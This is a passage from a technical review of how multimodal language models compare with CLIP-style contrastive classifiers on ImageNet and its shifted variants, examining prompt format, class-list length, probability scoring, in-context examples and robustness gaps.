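But the score doesn't show how often the multimodal models recognize the shape. Each image has two reasonable answers, the shape and the scene, and the model may give only one. A model that recognizes both the village and the cat but answers with something from the village gets no credit for the cat. According to the main text, the models were explicitly prompted to spot the shape, but the prompt in the methods section is only an instruction to classify the image. Most of the other models in the study named the scene about 60% of the time.

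The class list is also a problem because ImageNet has no class for fork, dolphin or paper clip, which are among the 16 shapes. A model that recognizes the fork can score only by picking a related object in the fork group. Lu and colleagues also don't describe any way to correct for answers outside the list, so a reply of "fork" may count as wrong.

Hemmat and colleagues had avoided the conflict between shape and scene. They asked about the shape, the scene or both, gave a short list of possible shapes, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right word, so a model could get full credit for naming both. Most models still identified only 10% to 30% of the shapes, although GPT-4o did better than the open models. The format of the full-list test therefore does not fully explain its low scores, at least for models of that generation.

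Neither the 15.2% nor the 21.2% can be used to calculate a robustness gap yet, because Lu and colleagues report no scores for the plain outlines. Hemmat and colleagues did check that models could name the outlines before hiding the outlines in scenes. Running the same check with the full list would show how many of the missed shapes a model can name as plain outlines.

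## Giving specialist models the same constraints: the EPFL evaluation of GPT-4o and others

Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) report full-list scores on several standard shift sets. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, they tested seven multimodal models on image classification and five other vision tasks, such as finding objects and estimating depth. For the other five tasks, they also put specialist vision models through the same steps as the multimodal ones, to measure how much the question format lowers accuracy. They ran no such control for classification, where the specialists answer in their usual way.

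### How the classification test works

1. The team tries several prompts on a small validation set and keeps the best one for each model.
2. The prompt lists all possible classes, and the model has to assign each image to one of them.
3. Each request contains 100 images.
4. The score is top-1 accuracy, as for an ordinary classifier.

Ramachandran and colleagues publish their prompts and code separately, and don't explain in the paper how they turn a reply into 100 labels. It's therefore unclear whether they count an out-of-list answer as wrong, or what they do when a model returns 99 answers for 100 images.

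These details probably matter little for GPT-4o. The EPFL evaluation reports 77.2%, while *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports 75.4% for the same August 2024 version under strict scoring and 76.4% after repair, using 625 classes and ten images per request.

On 500 ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell steeply as the number of images per request grew, while the larger reasoning models o1 and o3 improved. The EPFL team still used 100 images per request for consistency, so o4-mini's scores partly measure how well it handles long requests. Llama 3.2 may have a similar problem. It had such trouble with multiple images that the team gave it different prompts for three of the other tasks, but they mention no exception for classification.

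### Accuracy on the original and shifted images

The test includes ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of corrupted images. ImageNet-C applies distortions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-3DCC uses scene depth, so that fog, for example, gets thicker with distance. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
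|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9 | 84.2 | – | – | 95.5 | 74.2 |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 93.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 84.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 69.8 | 56.1 | 56.2 | 71.4 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 41.4 | 70.4 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 55.9 | 47.0 | 37.2 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
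| Qwen2-VL 72B | 55.5 | 49.4 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 49.2 | 48.2 | 34.5 | 34.4 | 65.1 | 47.1 |

The first two rows are the specialist models. Model Soups averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one large classifier, and OpenCLIP H is a contrastive classifier. The name "OpenCLIP H" doesn't identify the exact model. Sun and colleagues list 78.0% on ImageNet for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, so the EPFL baseline, at 84.4%, is probably a later version with different training.

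The next table gives the robustness gaps in percentage points, which are negative where a model did better on the shifted images.

| Model | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 6.7 | – | – | −4.5 | 16.7 |
| OpenCLIP H | 6.0 | 17.4 | 18.4 | −9.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 14.7 | 16.1 | −7.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.0 | 19.1 | 17.9 | −7.3 | 5.4 |
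| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.1 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 2.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 22.1 | 21.4 | −7.5 | 5.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.9 | 18.7 | 19.2 | −0.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6.2 | 16.6 | 19.1 | −10.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.9 | 14.7 | 14.8 | −15.9 | 2.0 |

### The least accurate model has the smallest gaps

Llama 3.2 has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine models and the smallest gap on four of the five shifted sets. The order of the multimodal models on sketches, from most to least accurate, is Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL, Llama, o4-mini. Their order from smallest to largest gap is Llama, Qwen2-VL, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between the two rankings is about zero.

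One reason is that a model with low accuracy has fewer points to lose. GPT-4o and Llama both lose 14.7 points on ImageNet-C, but GPT-4o keeps 81% of its ImageNet accuracy and Llama only 70%. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama keeps 96% of its accuracy on sketches, more than any other model. Llama may recognise sketches unusually well for its level, or many of its errors on photographs may come from handling the list and would occur with sketches too.

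The corruption sets allow the cleanest comparison because their images are altered copies of ImageNet photographs, with the same classes and labels. GPT-4o's accuracy drops 2 to 3 points less than OpenCLIP's from ImageNet to these sets, but the two models keep similar shares of their ImageNet accuracy. GPT-4o keeps 81% on ImageNet-C and 79% on ImageNet-3DCC, and OpenCLIP keeps 79% and 78%. Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models are resilient to corruptions and natural shifts. That seems fair for GPT-4o but generous for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which loses about a third of its accuracy on both corruption sets.

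On ImageNetV2, Gemini 2.0 Flash gains a point while most of the others lose between 4 and 9. The team doesn't report the order in which it sent the images, so grouping them by class could have raised scores on that set. If it did, it's odd that GPT-4o's results show no sign of it.

The ImageNet-R gaps are negative for eight of the nine models, including both specialists. As with Geigle and colleagues' questions, the comparison lacks a score for ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. If the ImageNet-R prompt lists only the 200 names, the error reductions that Zimmerli and colleagues measured for contrastive classifiers allow a rough correction. With it, GPT-4o would score 91% to 96% on photographs of the 200 classes, and Llama 80% to 90%. The gaps would then be about 7 to 11 points for GPT-4o and 15 to 25 for Llama, so Llama would be clearly less robust than GPT-4o despite having the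 most favourable gap in the table.

Models may also have been trained on ImageNet's photographs, which could raise the baseline and widen every gap. Ramachandran and colleagues tested the models on pictures that appeared online after the models' release and found no evidence of a problem. But their published examples cover object detection, segmentation and depth, so they don't rule out the problem for classification.

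### What the specialist control measures

Object detection, where the task is to draw a box around each object, shows how the control works. GPT-4o is bad at giving coordinates directly, so the team uses a prompt chain, a series of simpler questions. The model first names the objects in the picture. For each object, the program cuts the picture into a three-by-three grid and asks the model which cells contain part of the object. It discards the empty cells and repeats the process on what remains. The final area serves as the box.

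Even a perfect model's boxes would be slightly inaccurate, because the grid is coarse. To measure that loss, the team takes the boxes that Co-DETR, a specialist detector, normally predicts and runs the same grid search, keeping the cells that overlap those boxes. Any accuracy Co-DETR loses in the process must come from the grid.

The other tasks have similar controls. In segmentation, the model assigns a class to every part of the picture, and in grouping, it finds everything that belongs to the same object as a marked point. For both, the program first divides the picture into small patches of similar colour and texture, called superpixels. In the depth task, the model repeatedly judges which of two superpixels is farther away, and the program combines the answers into a map.

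In the table, AP is average precision, a standard detection score, and AP50 is a more lenient version that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Overlap is the average agreement between predicted and true regions. The last column shows how much the chain lowered the specialist's score, as a share of its original lead over GPT-4o.

| Task and measure | Specialist | Specialist with chain | GPT-4o | Chain's share of the lead |
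|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, AP | 80.2 | 51.5 | 31.9 | 59% |
| Detection, AP50 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 | 4% |
| Grouping, overlap | 80.9 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 39% |
| Segmentation, overlap | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 24% |
| Depth, rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 34% |

Giving Co-DETR the same constraints as GPT-4o reduces its apparent lead from 48 points of AP to 20. Under the lenient measure, the grid barely lowers Co-DETR's score and the lead is still 29 points, so coarse boxes don't explain GPT-4o's deficit there.

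The shares in the last column are approximate, because the grid may lower GPT-4o's score less than it lowers Co-DETR's. A model that often picks the wrong cells gains little from smaller ones. In a small test, finer grids and superpixels kept improving the specialists' scores, while GPT-4o's improved slightly and then levelled off.

A second control, the oracle, gives the correct answer at every step of the chain and scores 50.1 AP in detection. It scores 41.6 if it starts from GPT-4o's list of objects instead of the true one. Of the 18 points between GPT-4o and the full oracle, about 9 come from errors in GPT-4o's list of objects and 10 from errors in its answers about the grid. Co-DETR with the chain scores slightly higher than the oracle, so the oracle isn't a strict ceiling.

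These controls measure how much performance is lost to coarse output, but they can't measure how much is lost by working through language, because the specialist takes no prompt. It predicts from the whole image, and the program then degrades that prediction. If GPT-4o misunderstands the question or mixes up two crops, the resulting error still counts as a failure of vision.

### A control for classification

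Applying the same procedure literally to a classifier would hardly change its results. The tester would run OpenCLIP's predicted class name through the code that parses the multimodal models' replies, and the code would almost always return the same class. An ambiguous name such as "crane" could cause the images of one class to be marked wrong, lowering ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. This may be why the team left the control out.

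A fairer comparison would start by giving OpenCLIP the same class names for each dataset, and the same image resolution, as the multimodal models. The multimodal models would still have to handle a list of 1,000 names and 100 images per request, and a contrastive classifier has no equivalent of either constraint.

The tester could measure how much these constraints lower the multimodal model's score by taking vision out of its task. The tester would replace each image in the request with a line of text giving OpenCLIP's predicted class name, and the model would have to return the matching name from the list for all 100 lines. If it made no mistakes, its score would equal OpenCLIP's. Any shortfall would come from the list, the length of the request or how the reply was read.

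Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that o4-mini returned the right name for only 75% of the lines. After passing through o4-mini, OpenCLIP's answers would score about 63% on ImageNet and 55% on sketches. The gap between its two scores would shrink from 11 points to 8, even though OpenCLIP had recognised the same images as before. It would be fairer to compare o4-mini's own scores with these than with OpenCLIP's original 84% and 73%.

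Copying a name is easier than recognising an object and finding what the list calls it, so this test would probably underestimate the loss. Replacing some names with synonyms, such as "Wolfspitz" for "Keeshond", would make the test more realistic, but it would then also measure vocabulary. The tester would have to run it separately for each shift set because their class lists differ.

### How much the wording matters

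Ramachandran and colleagues also tested different prompts for each task on all the models except o1, o3 and o4-mini. They conclude that better models are less sensitive to prompt wording and that GPT-4o is the least sensitive on most tasks. They show the classification results only as a chart, without exact figures.

The EPFL evaluation reports how much the prompt affected results on surface normals, a task that involves judging which way each surface in a picture faces. Depending on which of five prompts GPT-4o received, the correlation between its answers and the truth along the vertical axis ranged from −0.63 to 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranged from −0.56 to 0.68. Asking the models to reason first helped greatly. Naming an object is a more familiar task, so the prompt probably matters much less there, but even a strong model can evidently depend on it.

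Choosing the best prompt for each model reduces the risk that one model does badly because of unlucky wording. This choice could still affect the robustness gap, because if the validation images are all ordinary photographs, the chosen prompt may suit photographs better than sketches.

Testers of contrastive classifiers often adapt the prompt wording to each dataset. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) puts "This is a sketch of a" before the class name for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R. These prompts include information about the kind of image in each dataset. A multimodal model given the same general prompt for every dataset lacks that information, so a fair comparison would provide it to both models or to neither.

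### What the evaluation cost

Sending 100 images at a time makes the full list affordable. A 10,000-token list would cost 2.5 cents per request at the $2.50 per million input tokens the team paid for GPT-4o. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the list alone would cost $1,250 with one image per request and $12.50 with 100.

| Model | Classification | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $299 | $1,509 |
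| GPT-4o | $224 | $851 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $143 | $976 |
| o4-mini | $50 | $548 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $10 | $50 |
| o1, subset only | $41 | $946 |
| o3, subset only | $23 | $388 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash comes within 3 points of GPT-4o on ImageNet and beats it on two of the distribution-shift datasets, at less than a twentieth of the cost.

### The newest models with shift-set scores

Because o1 and o3 were expensive, the team tested them on 1,000 images, the smallest subset size that preserved the ranking of the cheaper models well enough. GPT-4o's scores on the same subset, again in percent, allow a direct comparison.

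| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 87.2 | 69.1 |
| o1 | 77.9 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 85.3 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 72.1 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 86.2 | 66.1 |

o3 scores 1.2 points lower than GPT-4o on ImageNet-C, although Ramachandran and colleagues describe it as consistently better. o3's gap is 1.7 points smaller than GPT-4o's on sketches and 2.5 points larger on ImageNet-C. Differences this small mean little, because GPT-4o's own gaps change by up to 2.3 points between the subset and the main evaluation. The subset preserves the order of the models' accuracies but may not preserve their gaps.

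A short literature search found no scores for newer models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, from March 2026, covers the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its team used GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 because of problems with GPT-5's programming interface. The evidence therefore stops at these models:

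| Shift set | Newest models tested | Format |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | full class list, 100 images per request |
| ImageNet-A | Idefics-2, PaliGemma and others from 2024 | four options chosen by OpenCLIP |
| ObjectNet | Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and others from 2024 | 26 random options |

These scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The evidence is thinnest for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, whose newest scores come from small open models that chose from short lists. Testing a newer model on both with the full list need not be expensive. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images and ObjectNet's shared classes have about 18,600, so the test would take about 261 requests at 100 images each.

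## Comparing a multimodal model with its own image encoder

LLaVA-1.5 gets its image features from the encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Its developers kept that encoder frozen, training the rest of the model without changing it. CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 therefore start from the same features of every photograph, and any difference in accuracy must come from how those features are processed afterwards.

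In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) measured ImageNet accuracy of 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 74.8% for its image encoder, CLIP. CLIP chose from all 1,000 class names, while LLaVA answered an open-ended question and was marked correct only if its reply contained the class name. Accepting synonyms raised LLaVA's score by only 1.8 points, but answers that were too general still counted as wrong. The team then tried to find out how much of the 52-point difference comes from the question format.

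### From two names to 100

ImageNet's full class list is too long for LLaVA-1.5, so Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP the same shorter list for each image, containing the correct name and others chosen at random. They also tested BLIP-2, whose encoder comes from a contrastive model called EVA. Accuracy is in percent.

| Names in the list | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 7B | BLIP-2 | Random guessing |
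|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 94.3 | 14.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 11.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 8.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 92.7 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 1 |

CLIP's lead over LLaVA shrinks from 46 points with 100 names to 5.5 points with two, but the ratio of their errors grows. LLaVA makes about seven times as many errors as CLIP with 100 names and more than 20 times as many with two. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse than CLIP with two names.

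BLIP-2's scores can't be measuring its vision. It correctly names 25.3% of ImageNet's photographs when given no list of names, but only 14.3% when given two names to choose from, where random guessing would get 50%. It must usually be replying with something other than the names offered. LLaVA may have a milder form of this problem when the list is long.

### Scoring every name by probability

In label-probability scoring, an evaluator computes how probable each class name is as the model's reply and picks the most probable one. This avoids both long prompts and invalid replies. A name can consist of several tokens, and evaluators combine the tokens' probabilities in different ways. Summing the log probabilities favours short names, because each further token lowers the total. Averaging them removes that penalty.

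Common names also have an advantage, whatever the image shows. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with classifier-free guidance, which also uses the name's probability when the model gets no image:

score(c) = t × P(c | image, question) + (1 − t) × P(c | question)

If t is above 1, the second term is negative. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1.0% to "Samoyed" and 0.8% to "Keeshond" when shown an image of a Keeshond, and 0.6% and 0.1% without the image. With t = 2, "Samoyed" scores 1.4 and "Keeshond" 1.5, so the correction changes the answer to the right breed.

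The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on Stanford Cars. The last row is the contrastive model that supplied the image encoder.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | LLaVA-1.5, cars | BLIP-2, ImageNet | BLIP-2, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply contains the name | 22.8 | 0.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Probability, sum over tokens | 34.8 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| Probability, average over tokens | 35.3 | 18.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
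| Average, with guidance | 47.6 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 69.2 |
| Contrastive model | 74.8 | 77.5 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

On ImageNet, the best scoring rule cuts LLaVA's deficit from 52 points to 27. Prompting can understate a model's ability, and the car results show this even more clearly. With 100 car names in the prompt, LLaVA scores 1.0%, the same as guessing. When the evaluator compares probabilities instead, LLaVA picks the right name out of all 196 for 48.8% of the images.

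The rule for combining probabilities also matters a great deal. BLIP-2's ImageNet score is 5.1% or 38.7% depending on whether the evaluator corrects for common names, so "scored by probability" doesn't fully describe a test. The method is so slow that the team used only 1,000 images from each dataset, which leaves a margin of error of about 3 points. They tried several values of t, and if they report the best one for these same images, the last scores are slightly too high.

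### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the remaining 27 points could be due to the language model losing information about the image. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the features in LLaVA's last layer. It reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. A probe that used only the last token before the reply reached 76.9%. Most of the information is therefore still present when the model produces its first word.

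The probe learns from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs and can pick up the annotators' habits along with the classes, so it isn't a fair estimate of what LLaVA could answer without that training. The fair comparison is with the 85.2% result, which has the same advantage. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) gets strong classification results with only a few labelled examples and fewer than 5% of a multimodal model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

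After training on ImageNet's labels as text, LLaVA named 85.7% of the validation images correctly, so having to answer in words doesn't prevent accurate classification either. This training changed only the small network that connects the encoder to the language model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a lack of training data that connects images with class names. LLaVA's accuracy is 82.7% on classes whose names occur more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on those whose names occur fewer than ten times. Across all classes, the rank correlation between a name's frequency in that data and accuracy is 0.76 for LLaVA but −0.13 for CLIP, so the rare classes aren't simply harder to recognize.

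This correlation has another possible explanation. LLaVA was answering open-ended questions, and rare names are often specific, so a model that answers "dog" for a Keeshond is marked wrong even if it could identify the breed. In an experiment by Geigle and colleagues, the models chose among four names, which avoids this problem. They trained small LLaVA-style models and replaced a quarter of the pretraining images with ImageNet photographs from half of the classes. Captions that named the object, such as "a picture of a Keeshond", raised accuracy on those classes from 53.7% to 58.8%. Automatically written captions, which would often say only "dog", raised it to 55.1%. The naming captions lowered accuracy on the other half of the classes by 1.7 points.

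Naming the objects in training therefore helps a model recognise them, not just output their names more readily. But the 5-point gain is small compared with CLIP's lead, and this experiment used far fewer images than the largest models are trained on.

### The same four options for both

Geigle and colleagues also compared three multimodal models with the contrastive models that supplied their frozen encoders. LLaVA 1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP, Idefics-1 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, and InstructBLIP Flan-T5 uses EVA. Each multimodal model chose among the same four mined options as its contrastive model.

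The multimodal model scored lower than its image encoder on all nine FOCI datasets, by under 10 points on artefacts and by 40 to 50 points on cat and dog breeds. LLaVA gets 52.3% on the breeds, while *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% for the same type of CLIP model with all 37 breed names. CLIP can only do better with fewer names, so LLaVA must trail it by at least about 41 points. Evidently, CLIP's features separate the breeds well, but LLaVA makes poor use of them.

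A multimodal model's accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to its image encoder's. In the small LLaVA-style models, replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised accuracy on aircraft by 3 points, although SigLIP beats CLIP there by 27. On food, SigLIP leads CLIP by 2 points, but the same replacement raised the multimodal model's accuracy by 12. Geigle and colleagues nevertheless describe the contrastive model's accuracy as an upper bound on the multimodal model's.

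### When CLIP is wrong

On the ImageNet images that the contrastive model gets wrong, all three multimodal models fall to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Geigle and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder's errors carry over, which is their other argument for that bound.

Part of the fall would happen with any two models, because images that one model gets wrong are harder than average for other models too. Some have wrong labels, and some questions offer two true answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that one-fifth of the questions are unanswerable for such reasons, and every model gets 25% of them right by luck. On the rest, CLIP gets 95% and the language model 72%, and their errors are unrelated. The language model's overall accuracy is then 63%, about the same as LLaVA 1.5's on the real questions. But 79% of the questions CLIP gets wrong are unanswerable,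 and the language model scores only 35% on the full set of CLIP's errors. Its accuracy therefore falls by 28 points even if the two models don't share an encoder.

In the ImageNet-D experiments, MiniGPT-4 lost 24 points on ordinary photographs that all four surrogate models had misclassified, even though its encoder wasn't one of the surrogates. LLaVA, whose encoder was one, lost 38. The larger drop suggests that sharing an encoder with a surrogate has an additional effect, but LLaVA was also the weaker model to begin with.

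A score of 25% doesn't show whether the multimodal model repeats CLIP's mistakes. If it always did, it would score 0%, because CLIP's answer on these images is wrong by definition. The model could score 25% by guessing on every image, or by giving the same wrong answer as CLIP on half of them and getting half of the others right. Counting how often its wrong answers match CLIP's would distinguish these cases. If its errors were unrelated to CLIP's, about a third of them would match.

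Geigle and colleagues report how each of three multimodal models scores on the errors of the contrastive model that shares its image encoder. The most useful control would be to also score each one on the errors of the other two contrastive models, which would need no new model runs. If LLaVA scored much lower on CLIP's errors than on EVA's, the encoder it shares with CLIP would be the likely reason.

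### Tasks on which the multimodal model beats its encoder's owner

A multimodal model can be more accurate than CLIP even when it uses CLIP's image encoder. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested both kinds of model on pairs of photographs that differ only in where an object is, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A pair counts as correct if the model matches both photographs to their captions, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. On one set of pairs, CLIP gets 1.9% right and LLaVA-1.5, with the same frozen encoder, gets 93.2%. CLIP's accuracy on single photographs is 49.0%, so it nearly always picks the same caption for both photographs in a pair.

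The evaluator asks the language model whether the picture matches each caption, records the probability of "yes", and takes the caption with the higher probability as the model's answer. A constant preference for "yes" doesn't affect this comparison, and the model never has to produce a rare name. The evaluator could also use this method with class names, but would need one run per name.

LLaVA seems to succeed mainly because it uses more of the encoder's output. CLIP reduces a picture to one summary vector, while LLaVA gets 576 vectors, each for a small patch of the picture. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector, its accuracy on the left-or-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. The team also converted multimodal models into contrastive ones, and these still beat CLIP when both used cosine similarity, so the scoring method doesn't explain LLaVA's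 success.

None of these tests measures how well a model names the main object, which can be done well from a single summary vector. Patches might help when the object is small or partly hidden, as in some of ObjectNet's photographs, but this is a guess.

### A few labelled examples

Garosi and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons left out in-context learning, which multimodal models are good at. This means putting solved examples into the prompt, here images with their class names, without any further training. They tested it with full-list questions on the ten datasets that Conti and colleagues had used.

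A contrastive classifier can use labelled examples too. A method called Tip-Adapter raises a class's score if the image resembles the examples of that class:

score(c) = cos(image, name of c) + ω × sum of cos(image, each example of c)

where ω sets the weight of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 with Tip-Adapter | 72.9 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
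| CLIP ViT-B/32 with Tip-Adapter | 62.6 | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.3 | 68.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.2 | 61.3 | 76.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 38.5 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 |

With 16 examples, Qwen2-VL almost catches up with the best CLIP model. The examples come from a pool of 16 labelled images per class, or 3,136 images for the 196 kinds of car. Tip-Adapter uses the whole pool, while Qwen2-VL gets only the 16 images that look most like the test image, as picked by a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32.

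CLIP may be responsible for this result, rather than the multimodal model. Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, found that older multimodal models with retrieved examples did no better than a majority vote over the examples' labels. Garosi and colleagues therefore report such a vote as a control. With ViT-B/32, the vote gets 64.8%, 14 points less than Qwen2-VL, so Qwen2-VL isn't just picking the most common label among the examples.

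But the retrieved examples also shorten the list of possible answers. They contain at most 16 different class names, often including the right one, so a model could do well by choosing among those names and ignoring the other 180 kinds of car. Giving the large CLIP model only the retrieved names would control for this, which the majority vote does not.

A model's answers depend strongly on the examples in its prompt. According to the supplement to *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, 16 randomly chosen examples lower Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 61.3% to 12.6%. *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that retrieved examples consistently work better than random ones.

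The near-tie on average hides large differences between datasets. Accuracy is again in percent, and CLIP is the ViT-L/14 model.

| Dataset | CLIP, no examples | Qwen2-VL, no examples | CLIP, 16 examples | Qwen2-VL, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 32.7 | 50.3 | 44.3 | 70.0 |
| Textures | 53.7 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 74.8 |
| Cars | 76.8 | 16.4 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.5 | 86.8 | 94.2 | 80.8 |
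| Satellite images | 60.2 | 33.9 | 77.7 | 53.8 |

Qwen2-VL beats CLIP on aircraft and textures even without examples. Examples raise its score by 67 points on cars but lower it by 6 points on cat and dog breeds. On satellite images, it does worse than a majority vote over the examples it was shown, which scores 73.4%.

For open-ended questions, Garosi and colleagues propose CIRCLE, a method that needs no labels. The model names 16 images, then renames each one using the other 15 as examples, and repeats this several times before it labels the test image. On everyday objects and places, Qwen2-VL's score from a Llama judge rises from 78.7% to 91.5%. Part of such gains may come from the metric, because CIRCLE outputs several labels, which gives the judge more chances to find a match. On cars and aircraft, Phi-3.5-Vision with CIRCLE scores 99.6% from the judge, but its average similarity to the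 labels is only about 33%, so the judge is probably accepting very general answers again.

None of the ten datasets is a shift set, and examples would complicate a robustness test. If the examples came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, the small CLIP model would have to find photographs of the right class for each sketch or painting. When it failed, the multimodal model would get misleading examples, which could widen the gap. If the examples were sketches, the test images would no longer be unfamiliar, and the test would measure adaptation instead of robustness.

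### Do multimodal models classify worse?

The strongest evidence that multimodal models classify images worse than models like CLIP comes from the simplest test. When choosing between two random names, LLaVA-1.5 makes more than 20 times as many errors as the CLIP model whose encoder it uses, and neither the length of the list nor the required level of detail can explain the gap. CLIP also does better with harder options on every dataset that Geigle and colleagues tried. The gap also appears beyond older, small models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, GPT-4o is still almost 5 points behind SigLIP 2, even with corrected labels and the better format for GPT-4o.

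However, LLaVA-1.5 is easy to beat. Its developers connected the encoder to the language model using about 1.2 million images, whereas CLIP's encoders learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The probe finds most of the missing information inside LLaVA, and training one small network is enough to recover it. Liu and colleagues found that newer models come close to contrastive classifiers when choosing among 26 random options, and Qwen2-VL beats CLIP on aircraft when given the full list of options and no examples. These results are evidence against the idea that writing answers as text causes the deficit.

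These positions conflict less than they seem to. Multimodal models from 2023 and early 2024 named objects less accurately than the contrastive models they were built from. The evidence that this gap was unavoidable is weak, and most of it points to training data as the cause. Tests of LLaVA can't show whether the newest models still lag. The paired test can't always show this either, because if a developer trains the encoder along with the rest of the model, there is no contrastive model with identical features to compare it with.

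Garosi and colleagues show that a model can catch up when given help, but this doesn't show that it does as well without help. They compare it only with the original CLIP models, not with SigLIP or other stronger successors.

### What has to be equal

For a comparison between a multimodal model and a contrastive classifier to hold, several things must be the same for both.

- Both choose among the same candidates for each image. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 74.8% with 1,000 names and 99.8% with two, so a difference in list length can outweigh any difference between models.
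- The class names have the same wording, since an obscure name such as "sorrel" may hurt one model much more than the other.
- Both get comparable prompts. Zhang and colleagues gave CLIP a single template to match the language model's single question. Sun and colleagues list 76.6% for what appears to be the same CLIP model, so this choice may have cost it about 2 points. LLaVA's own score varied by 3 points across three wordings.
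- Guessing is worth the same. A contrastive classifier always picks one of the names, while a multimodal model can reply with something else and fall below chance, as BLIP-2 did. The evaluator should either force a valid answer or report the invalid ones separately.
- Neither model is related to the one that chose the images or distractors. In the paired test, Idefics-1 and its contrastive partner don't meet this condition, because both are close relatives of the OpenCLIP model that mined the options.

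If these conditions hold on both the original and the shift set, a paired test can show where a robustness gap comes from. Call CLIP's accuracy minus the multimodal model's accuracy the shortfall. Then

multimodal model's gap = CLIP's gap + (shortfall on shift set − shortfall on original set)

Suppose CLIP's accuracy drops from 90% to 80% and the multimodal model's from 70% to 55%. CLIP's own drop matches 10 of the 15 points the multimodal model loses, and the rest of the model adds 5, which widens its shortfall against CLIP from 20 points to 25. Geigle and colleagues come close to this comparison. They report multimodal scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but not the scores of the corresponding contrastive models on the same four-option questions.

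### Effective robustness in another format

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) writes out the formula for effective robustness with its baseline on the logit scale:

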